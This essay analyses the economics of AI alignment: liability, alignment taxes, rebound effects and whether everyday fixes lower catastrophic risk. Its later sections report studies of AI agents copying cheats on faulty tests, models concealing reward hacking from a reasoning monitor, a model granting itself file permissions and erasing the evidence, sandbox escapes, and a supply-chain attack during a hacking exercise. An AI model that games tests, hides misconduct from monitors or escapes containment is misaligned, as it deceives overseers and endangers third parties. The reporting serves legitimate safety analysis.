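For smaller catastrophes, some investors do have reason to consider more than the AI company's profits. Dharmapala and Khanna, in *Controlling Externalities*, describe a growing literature on "universal owners", such as index funds, that hold shares in nearly every company. Ball's attack would hurt their other holdings, so they might want an AI company to buy the safeguard even if that reduced its profits. How much they cared would depend on how the $5 trillion was split between listed companies and households. They would also need the power to make the company buy it. At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

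### Executives and investors would die too

If AI killed everyone, the people who built it would die too. On one view, this already gives them the best possible reason to be careful, so they don't need the threat of legal liability as well.

Weil replies that destroying the world is bad for the person who does it, but not nearly as bad as the deaths of eight billion people. Suppose the disaster in Ball's example would kill everyone, with the same yearly chance of 0.1%. For an executive who owns 1% of the company, the $2 billion safeguard would cost $20 million a year and cut her own chance of dying by 1 in 2,000. American officials value preventing one death at about $10 million, which would make that reduction worth $5,000 to an ordinary person. Even if the executive values her life at $1 billion, it is worth only $500,000 to her, so she declines the safeguard. At just $1 million a life,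 the same reduction is worth $4 trillion a year to everyone on Earth.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes the same point about careers. In its example, a woman leads a project to train the largest AI model so far, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. She cares a great deal about the future of humanity, but not ten times as much as her career, so she goes ahead. If she also expects a rival to train the model anyway, stopping seems to achieve even less.

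Many leaders of AI companies seem to think the danger is real. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25% and Elon Musk has said around 20%. Both keep building AI, but they may believe the world is safer if they build it than if somebody else does, so this doesn't prove that they disregard their own deaths. Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, notes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with the idea of being the safe one. He thinks their founders, like everyone else, are both excited by technology and scared of it, and that they go ahead as people usually have.

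The argument also applies only to disasters that kill nearly everyone. If an engineered virus killed a million people at random, any particular executive would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying. Ball's cyberattack might not kill any executives.

The argument is good, though, when the risk of extinction is large and near. If the executive thought the yearly chance was 10%, halving it would be worth $50 million to her, and she would pay her $20 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is around a 10% chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*. That is roughly 1% a year, which would make the safeguard worth $5 million to her, still less than the $20 million she would have to pay. But if a million people owned the company equally, each would pay $2,000 a year for the safeguard, less than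 the $5,000 it was worth to an ordinary person when the risk was only 0.1%.

A whole country can spread the cost further still. The economist Charles Jones has estimated how much a country should spend to reduce the risk from AI, even if its people care only about their own survival over the next ten years. *Preventing the Terminator scenario* reports his result that the country should spend 15.3% of GDP every year if AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in that time and spending can halve that chance. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. These figures are so high because each person pays only a share of the cost but gets the whole benefit of staying alive, whereas a company acting alone pays for everybody.

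Self-preservation should therefore make executives more willing to be careful together than alone, and there are some signs of this. When Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development in both the United States and China, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly supported him. GZERO Media suspects they also have a financial motive, because the companies face bottlenecks in building data centres and would benefit from a slower race. Harvard Gazette reports that OpenAI has also announced a pause in training its most advanced models over safety concerns. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business pressure. He and the other founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so they can keep that promise even if the new shareholders object.

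## When a private saving also lowers social cost

Suppose the claim is true, and a firm saves money by switching to a better-aligned system, even after paying any damages. Whether social cost also falls depends on how the switch affects external harm, H.

Social cost equals private cost plus (1 − λ)H, the harm that outsiders are left with. For two systems that do the same tasks and have the same λ, it follows that:

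Change in social cost = change in private cost + (1 − λ) × change in H

If H falls or stays the same, a private saving guarantees a social saving. If H rises, society still saves as long as the rise is smaller than the firm's saving divided by (1 − λ). At λ = 0.2, a firm that saves $30,000 leaves society better off unless H rises by more than $37,500. (The limit is higher than the saving because the $30,000 is what remains after the firm has paid its fifth of the extra harm.)

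### Three replacements for a coding agent

A company with λ = 0.2 is considering replacing its coding agent. A careful agent would follow instructions more closely, so it would delete fewer files and crash fewer websites. A pushy agent would finish more jobs without help, partly by ignoring the limits that websites set for automated visitors. A courteous agent would check each site's rules before visiting, which would slow it down. The figures are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year.

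| Replacement | Change in C + D | Change in H | Result for the company | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | −40 | −50 | Saves 50 | Saves 90 |
| Pushy agent | −40 | +50 | Saves 30 | Loses 10 |
| Courteous agent | +20 | −50 | Loses 10 | Saves 30 |

The company will buy the careful agent without pressure from a regulator, but it counts only $50,000 of the $90,000 benefit. If the agent cost another $60,000 a year in computing power, the company would turn it down, even though society would still gain $30,000 overall.

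The buyer will also buy the pushy agent, and could truthfully report that the new system was cheaper and needed less supervision. Damages would deter it only if λ were above 0.8.

The company rejects the courteous agent. By the company's accounts, switching to that agent carries a positive alignment tax of $10,000, although the switch would save everyone combined, including the company, $30,000. The company would switch if λ were above 0.4, or if somebody paid it a little over $10,000 a year. A firm that declines a safeguard because its liability is capped at its own worth is in the same position, but with far larger sums.

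So a private account understates the value of alignment whenever H falls, and overstates it whenever H rises.

How much the chance of an accident must rise to cancel a saving depends on how much harm the accident does. The company with ten programmers saved $20,800 a year from better alignment and paid no damages, so society gains unless H rises by more than $20,800. The yearly chance of crashing the online grocer's website, at $60,000 a time, would have to rise by 35 percentage points to cancel that saving. For a $5 trillion cyberattack, an extra chance of 1 in 240 million a year would be enough. If a million such companies switched, they would save $20.8 billion a year, and an extra chance of 1 in 240 a year would cancel it. Nobody can measure so small a change in risk for a single firm, and hardly anyone could measure the change for all million.

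The formula also holds only if λ stays the same, and a new system can change it. Suppose an agent starts to identify its owner to every website it visits, so more victims can make a claim and λ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If H is $100,000, the company's private cost rises by $30,000 while social cost doesn't change. Likewise, a company that made its agent harder to trace would lower its private cost without lowering social cost.

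### Cheaper systems do more work

A cheaper system usually gets more use. Suppose a developer improves its model so that external harm per task halves, from $0.010 to $0.005, and customers respond by running 4 billion tasks a year instead of 1 billion. Because of this volume effect, total external harm doubles from $10 million to $20 million, even though each task is safer.

Welfare can rise despite the added harm, because people benefit from the extra 3 billion tasks. The added $10 million of harm is a third of a cent per extra task, so society is better off if the average extra task is worth more than that to its user after running costs. Some of the tasks still won't be worth doing. At λ = 0.2, a user pays only 0.1 cents of the 0.5 cents of harm that each task causes, and so will run a task worth 0.2 cents. Even if society is better off overall, the benefits go to users and the grocer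 has more crashes.

In 1865, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), such a rebound requires both a gain in efficiency and elastic demand, which means that a 1% fall in price raises use by more than 1%.

An engine that burns half as much coal per job also halves the fuel cost per job, so total coal use rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Alignment has no fixed threshold, because cost and harm can fall by different amounts. The company with ten programmers saved about 10%. If harm per task also halved, use would have to more than double for total harm to rise, which would take an elasticity above about 6.6. If harm per task fell by only 5%, an elasticity of 0.5 would be enough for total harm to rise.

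### How use responds to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of how AI use responds to price. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Several firms often host the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could see how daily use changed with price while the model stayed the same. When the price was 1% lower, developers used about 1.1% more tokens.

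That figure includes customers who only switched hosts and requests that OpenRouter's software sent to the cheapest host. Demirer and colleagues conclude that market-wide demand responds less than this in the short run. They don't rule out a much larger response over several years, since firms take time to decide what to use AI for.

OpenRouter's paid token use grew 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, while the average price fell 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). These raw figures imply an elasticity of about 2, which overstates the effect of price because the models also got much better during those months. The same report puts a measure of elasticity at 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth. In the most recent four-week comparison, use rose 39% but spending did not grow.

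OpenAI's discount on two models, Terra and Luna, was close to an experiment because a related model, Sol, stayed at full price. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 11% for Sol. The two discounted models went from 0.7% of all OpenRouter tokens to 7.8%, mostly by taking share from other companies' models. When a customer switches models, total use may hardly change, and the volume effect depends on whether the new model does more harm per task than the old one.

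But some of the response is new work. OpenAI expects lower prices to make it economical to analyze documents at large scale and sort customer messages across a broad range of uses. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the price American businesses pay for a million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents, based on company spending data from Ramp, an expense management firm. Token use kept growing while spending slowed, according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*. This is roughly what one would expect if elasticity were near 1.

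An elasticity near 1 for token prices can imply a much higher elasticity for the full cost of a task, because tokens are only part of that cost. The company with ten programmers spent $60,000 of its $210,400 on inference, so a 10% cut in token prices would lower its full cost by less than 3%. If that cut raised its use by about 11%, as an elasticity near 1 implies, the elasticity for full cost would be nearly 4. The 10% saving from better alignment, most of which comes from people's time, would then raise use by about half. Total harm would still fall if harm per task had halved, but it would rise if harm per task had fallen by less than a third.

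### How use responds to reliability

Buyers seem to care about more than price. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, suggests that one reason is that developers hesitate to build deeply on cheap models that aren't quite reliable. It also suggests that improving reliability often increases a model's use as much as cutting its price does. Similarly, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the tasks businesses run most through direct access to Claude tend to be the more expensive ones.

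None of this evidence separates the effect of reliability from the effects of brand, speed, privacy or abilities that the tests miss. Still, if better alignment makes a model more reliable, it can lead people to use the model more even when the price per token stays the same. An elasticity estimated from prices alone would then understate the increase in use.

### Trusted agents get more freedom

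Equal use must also mean equal permissions. Firms may supervise a better-behaved agent less, which can increase the harm to outsiders. Suppose an agent makes 200 mistakes per million tasks that could hurt outsiders. Staff check every task and catch 90% of the mistakes, so 20 get through. A better-aligned agent makes only 100 such mistakes, so the firm checks only half the tasks. Staff now catch 45 mistakes and 55 get through. Harm per task therefore nearly triples, while the firm's review bill falls by half.

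Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best evidence on whether people behave like this. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can approve each action or let the agent go ahead without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Growing trust would explain the increase, but so would the fact that people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so some people may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

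Experienced users still paid attention, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That could work well when an agent slowly goes wrong, but it would help less when a single command takes a website offline before anyone has read the command.

Two other findings fit the idea that people loosen their control as they come to rely on an agent. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so people's habits probably changed as well as the models' abilities. Supervision also fell as performance improved among Anthropic's own staff, who are not typical customers. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success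 rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Humans also supervised harder work less. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws. Most agent actions were still low-risk, and about 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. All these figures come from one developer, and Claude itself did the classifying.

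Broader data on delegation are mixed. During 2025, the share of Claude conversations in which people handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39%, which Anthropic took as a sign of growing trust. But Anthropic (2026) reports that by November, people on Claude.ai were again more likely to work with the model than to leave the work to it.

Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, doubts that businesses have handed much work over to autonomous AI. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh of weekly token use. At the businesses in Ramp's data, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as Sunday's share of company card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

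The weekly pattern is good evidence that employees start the work, but weaker evidence that they supervise it, because an agent that runs unwatched for 45 minutes on a Tuesday afternoon looks the same in these data as one whose owner approves every step. The fear of fully autonomous software factories therefore seems premature, but a gradual loosening of supervision during the working day is still quite likely.

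### Why a firm stops buying alignment

A firm chooses how much alignment to pay for, and it stops when the next step would cost more than it saves. In the next invented example, a firm with λ = 0.2 can improve its system in five steps that cost $10,000 each. All figures are in thousands of dollars, and net gains are what remains after subtracting the cost of the step.

| Step | Fall in D | Fall in H | Firm's net gain | Society's net gain |
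|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | −2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −8.2 | −5 |

The firm takes two steps, which cost $20,000 and save it $62,000. It can truthfully say that alignment returned more than three dollars for every dollar spent. It stops there because a third step would cost $10,000 and save the firm only $8,000, but taking two more steps would be best for society.

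If the firm took four steps, it would be $34,000 better off than with no alignment, so the alignment tax on this well-aligned system is negative by the usual definition. The firm still won't buy it, because stopping at two steps would leave it $42,000 better off than with no alignment.

The average return on past alignment work doesn't show whether the next step would be profitable. Most of the evidence that alignment saves money concerns steps that companies have already taken, and they took many of those steps because they were profitable. InstructGPT's extra training was cheap and made the product much better, so any company would have taken that step. Its success doesn't show what a tenth or twentieth step would return.

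If research produced a method that cut the cost of each step from $10,000 to $7,000, the firm would take the third step as well, and H would fall by another $10,000 without any new law. This is a good reason to fund work that makes alignment cheaper, as AE Studio wants governments to do. Raising λ above 0.4 would also get the firm to take the third step, and raising it above 0.8 would get it to take the fourth.

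The benefit of spending more on verification, meaning checks that discourage AI agents from diverting computing capacity from useful work, can also depend on where the money comes from. In Pinter's model, such diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and each firm ignores its own small contribution to that risk. People could be better off if all firms moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification. The benefit is less certain if firms spend more on verification but keep the same capacity. When every firm's agents do more useful work, wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and restores some of the agents' incentive to divert.

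## Whether fixing everyday failures reduces catastrophic risk

Comparing the social cost of two AI systems requires knowing how the external harm H differs between them, and much of H may be a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Nobody can observe that chance directly, although developers and customers can observe everyday failures, such as an agent that ignores an instruction or claims to have fixed something it hasn't. The claim that cheap alignment protects the public therefore assumes that catastrophes become less likely as everyday failures become rarer.

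The oil company BP once made a similar assumption. In March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also safe from major accidents. Handrails and gloves prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel, so BP could have learned very little about explosions even from accurate injury figures.

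Whether fixing an AI's everyday failures reduces catastrophic risk depends on what causes those failures. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 everyday mistakes a year. Carelessness causes 900, and the other 100 happen because the agent is willing to break a rule to finish a task. Each rule-breaking mistake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, while careless mistakes never cause one.

| What the developer fixes | Everyday mistakes left | Yearly chance of a disaster |
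|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1% |
| 800 careless mistakes | 200 | 1% |
| 80 cases of rule-breaking | 920 | 0.2% |

Customers would pay much more to be rid of the 800 careless mistakes, and the disaster would be exactly as likely as before.

Real coding agents may show a similar pattern. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, complaints became rarer, but a smaller share of them concerned faulty code and a larger share concerned ignored constraints and false progress reports. Rule-breaking may therefore have declined more slowly than careless mistakes.

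### Cheating as a shared cause

Reward hacking is the best candidate for a common cause of everyday and catastrophic failures. It leaves deployers with work to redo, and OpenAI thinks it was a main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, a developer that trains its agents not to cheat, even if only to satisfy customers tired of fake successes, also makes another break-in less likely.

The case is stronger if small cheats lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which reward hacking spread from some tasks to unrelated ones. They include studies by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who call the wider effect "natural emergent misalignment" in their title, and by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who state in theirs that hacking harmless tasks "generalizes to misaligned behavior". On this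 view, a developer can prevent some severe failures it hasn't foreseen by fixing the cheating it already sees.

Vaid's own experiments examined how cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer. Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each one. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, including all those in this table.

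| The agent's situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| The same new problem, after seeing an empty record | 32% |

The 70% figure supports the idea of a shared cause, because the agents kept cheating on a problem where they had no cheat to copy. But the habit didn't spread far. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, only slightly more than the 32% who cheated after receiving an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

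One sentence in the instructions was enough to get agents to cheat. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, and a teammate's cheat also showed them how to cheat.

Deployers might want several of the remedies anyway. Vaid suggests that a system should accept a program only after it passes hidden tests, which would also catch the broken software that customers complain about. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% cheated if the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. So a firm that is careful about what it accepts would save on rework and also stop one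 bad example from reaching a whole team of agents.

The cheats in these experiments were everyday failures on programming puzzles, and they hurt nobody. Vaid shows that cheating can spread, but does not show that an agent that cheats on a test is more likely to attack a hospital. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Yet Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

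### Safety that companies adopt for profit

Any techniques that reduce both everyday and catastrophic failures would have a big practical advantage over other safeguards. Some supporters call them alignment windfalls, meaning investments that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and to improve its profits within 3 to 12 months. Training on human feedback is a standard example. Another is an AI research assistant that breaks a question into small steps that a person can check. Its customers stake their reputations on its answers, so they will pay to be able to check them, and the same transparency could help people supervise a much stronger system.

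Firms can adopt a windfall without coordinating. Each firm delays a costly safeguard until its rivals adopt it or a law requires it, because going first means falling behind. A windfall is profitable even if no rival uses it, and once one firm has it, the others have a reason to copy it. Even companies that would never spend money on safety for its own sake have this incentive, but they need to know about the technique. Startups tend to change direction every month or two, and any firm that finds a windfall has good reason to keep it secret, so supporters want researchers to look for windfalls and publish them.

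The weakness is that profits are evidence only that a technique makes money. Whether it will also help with very powerful AI is a guess that the market never tests. The same supporters list other safety work that costs companies money, such as preparing for situations unlike those in training, looking for models that behave well until some rare trigger appears, and stopping agents from gathering resources and power, which may make the agents less valuable in the short term. These problems are closer to the catastrophes people worry about than most windfalls are.

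Another objection is that alignment research can be useful without making safe AI cheaper relative to dangerous AI. Suppose a powerful but dangerous system would cost $10 billion to build, and an equally capable safe one would cost $15 billion. A new technique makes every model more reliable and cuts both costs by a fifth, to $8 billion and $12 billion. Customers get better products, but the dangerous system is still a third cheaper, and more groups can now afford it.

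Supporters of the negative alignment tax accept that this can happen. They hope for a technique that can't make a model useful without also making it safe. Human-feedback training isn't such a technique, because an attacker can remove the model's refusals while keeping it useful. Nobody has yet shown that any other technique meets this standard.

### Do better products score better on safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether AI models become safer as they become more capable. They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. This score is the first principal component, the single weighted mix of results that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their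 results on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure is Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For n models with no ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety. Four of them have ranks that differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

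Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. These are some of their results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
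| Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not repeating back the user's opinions | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A test of which answers people prefer measured capability about as well as a typical capability benchmark did, and those agreed with one another by 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, get higher scores on such safety benchmarks and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

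Their example of calibration shows how this can happen without dishonesty. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), where lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60%. The overconfident model scores 0.098 and the perfectly calibrated one scores 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards being right. A measure of calibration alone had a 20% correlation with accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the Brier score.

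The negative results matter most for catastrophic risk. Better models gave more truthful answers, which customers want, but their answers also agreed with users more, and the models contained more knowledge about weapons. Commercial progress alone would have improved some kinds of safety and made others worse.

The study compared different companies' models as they were in 2024, rather than fixing one model's everyday failures and measuring what else changed. The negative correlations also need not hold for later models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this later and more capable model was far less sycophantic than earlier ones. Developers can evidently reduce sycophancy in more capable models when they try, and public embarrassment over it gave them a reason to try. Reducing a model's knowledge of biology is harder, since many customers want it.

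### Training that hides failures

Some critics go further and argue that human-feedback training increases catastrophic risk. Raters can punish only what they recognise as bad, so a model trained this way may still take bad actions that they would miss, and its clean record then makes people too confident in it. The training also makes the product sell better, and the revenue pays for more powerful models.

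Defenders reply that a model without this training would be no better, because it would help anyone make bombs or anthrax if asked. They are right, but the critics could be right too, because training can prevent a great deal of ordinary harm and also remove the warning signs people would have used to detect a rarer problem.

Something like this happened in experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), which Vaid describes. They used a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning and successfully flagged cheating. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the model hard against it, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed its intent. A deployer counting the monitor's alerts would have thought the problem had nearly gone away. In later work, models learned to hide their cheating even when the training penalised only their final actions,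 and the habit carried over to new tasks.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found cover-ups in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most powerful models. One version inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't allowed to make, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. The visible behaviour looked harmless, and the user would have seen a finished task and had no reason to complain. Researchers discovered the cover-up by examining the model's internal activity, where patterns associated with concealment and strategic manipulation had become active. Anthropic says such cases were extremely rare, and the final version seems to behave better. Anthropic also thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

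Catching such behaviour may become harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Customers notice when an agent fails, but they are much less likely to notice that its reasoning has become less informative. They therefore won't pay a developer to keep the reasoning readable unless they understand why that matters.

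### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

The best recent evidence for the claim comes from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the agent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

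| Model | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

That is a fall from about 700 scenarios to fewer than 60, in a model that is also better at finding software flaws. Escaping a sandbox is much closer to a catastrophic failure than a bug in a web page is, and the rate fell while the product improved. (Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by only three or four scenarios, which could easily be chance.)

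The improvements customers pay for may not have caused the fall in escapes. Anthropic may have trained against escapes directly, since it had good reason to after its models' incidents that summer. Mythos 5.1 escaped about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic reports that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often went along when a developer's instructions told it to assert something false.

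Some evidence suggests that the sandbox test reflects how models behave outside it. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5, which did worst of the five models in the sandbox, a hacking exercise on a simulated network with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In one case, the model tried to tamper with software that other people would install, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

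The bigger doubt is whether models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested both that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. It makes sense that this figure is much lower than 96%, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior.

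In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 never escapes when awareness of a test affects its choice, so every escape happens in the remaining scenarios. If awareness affects 43% of scenarios, the model escapes in 5.4% of the others (3.1 divided by 0.57), still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If awareness affects 96% of scenarios, the model escapes in 78% of the others, and the test is almost worthless as a guide to real use. The percentages come from different tests, so neither 5.4% nor 78% is an estimate.

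It isn't clear that models behave better when they suspect a test, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, it misbehaved more in some cases. Transformer reports that even then it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so test awareness accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects a fairly innocent cause, that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

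OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which the models most inclined to reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that thinks a situation is fake may see no harm in breaking the rules. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned this way during the hacking exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The belief that the situation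 was a test therefore only partly explains the attacks.

cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in either direction. Until someone measures this, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that the model behaves better in tests, but weaker evidence that it does so elsewhere.

### Stronger models can do more damage

Even a model that truly behaves better can be more dangerous. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. To explain this, Anthropic compared the model to a mountaineering guide, as Transformer recounts. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but people hire experienced guides for more dangerous climbs.

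The expected damage from severe misbehaviour is the number of opportunities, times the chance of misbehaviour at each one, times the average damage when it happens. The rate of escapes in the sandbox fell by a factor of about 12.6 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Suppose real behaviour improved by the same factor. If firms then gave the new model four times as many opportunities to escape, and each escape did four times as much damage, the expected damage would rise by about a quarter.

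Both multipliers could be large. Firms give more work and more freedom to agents they trust, and a more capable agent can do more with a stolen password. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi writes that if Anthropic had let anyone with a credit card use Mythos Preview, attackers would have learned of previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. A weak model with the same motives as a strong one might fail to break in anywhere, so its developer would have no incident to learn from.

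Some severe failures may therefore be impossible to find, let alone fix, in today's models. An agent that can't copy itself to another server won't do so, whatever its training, and its good record is no evidence of what a more capable successor would do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at acting without anyone noticing, but judged that these covert capabilities were not yet strong enough to overturn its conclusion that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees. Anthropic will have to make this judgement again for each new model.

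This argument has limits too. If future models are trained much like today's, and reward hacking still causes much of their rule-breaking, then removing it now is a good start. A developer that can't stop a coding agent from faking test results would be rash to expect better behavior from an agent that runs a power station.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A direct experiment would compare three versions of the same model. One would get only the training that customers pay for, such as making fewer coding errors and reporting progress accurately. Another would get training aimed at rule-breaking, and the third would get neither. Researchers would give all three the same tools and permissions, then put them in realistic situations where they could do serious damage of kinds that did not appear in their training. If the version trained for customers caused fewer severe incidents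 than the version with neither kind of training, the result would support the claim. If only the version trained against rule-breaking did so, everyday alignment would be more like BP's handrails, reducing everyday failures but not catastrophic risk.

The experiment is practical for moderately rare failures but not for the rarest. Researchers would need about 4,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would need about 47 million runs of each to detect a fall from one in a million to one in two million. Using a clean record to show that failures are very rare also takes many runs. If a model has no severe failures in n independent runs, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For Claude Opus 5.5 and its 84 honest answers,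 that limit is about 3.5%.

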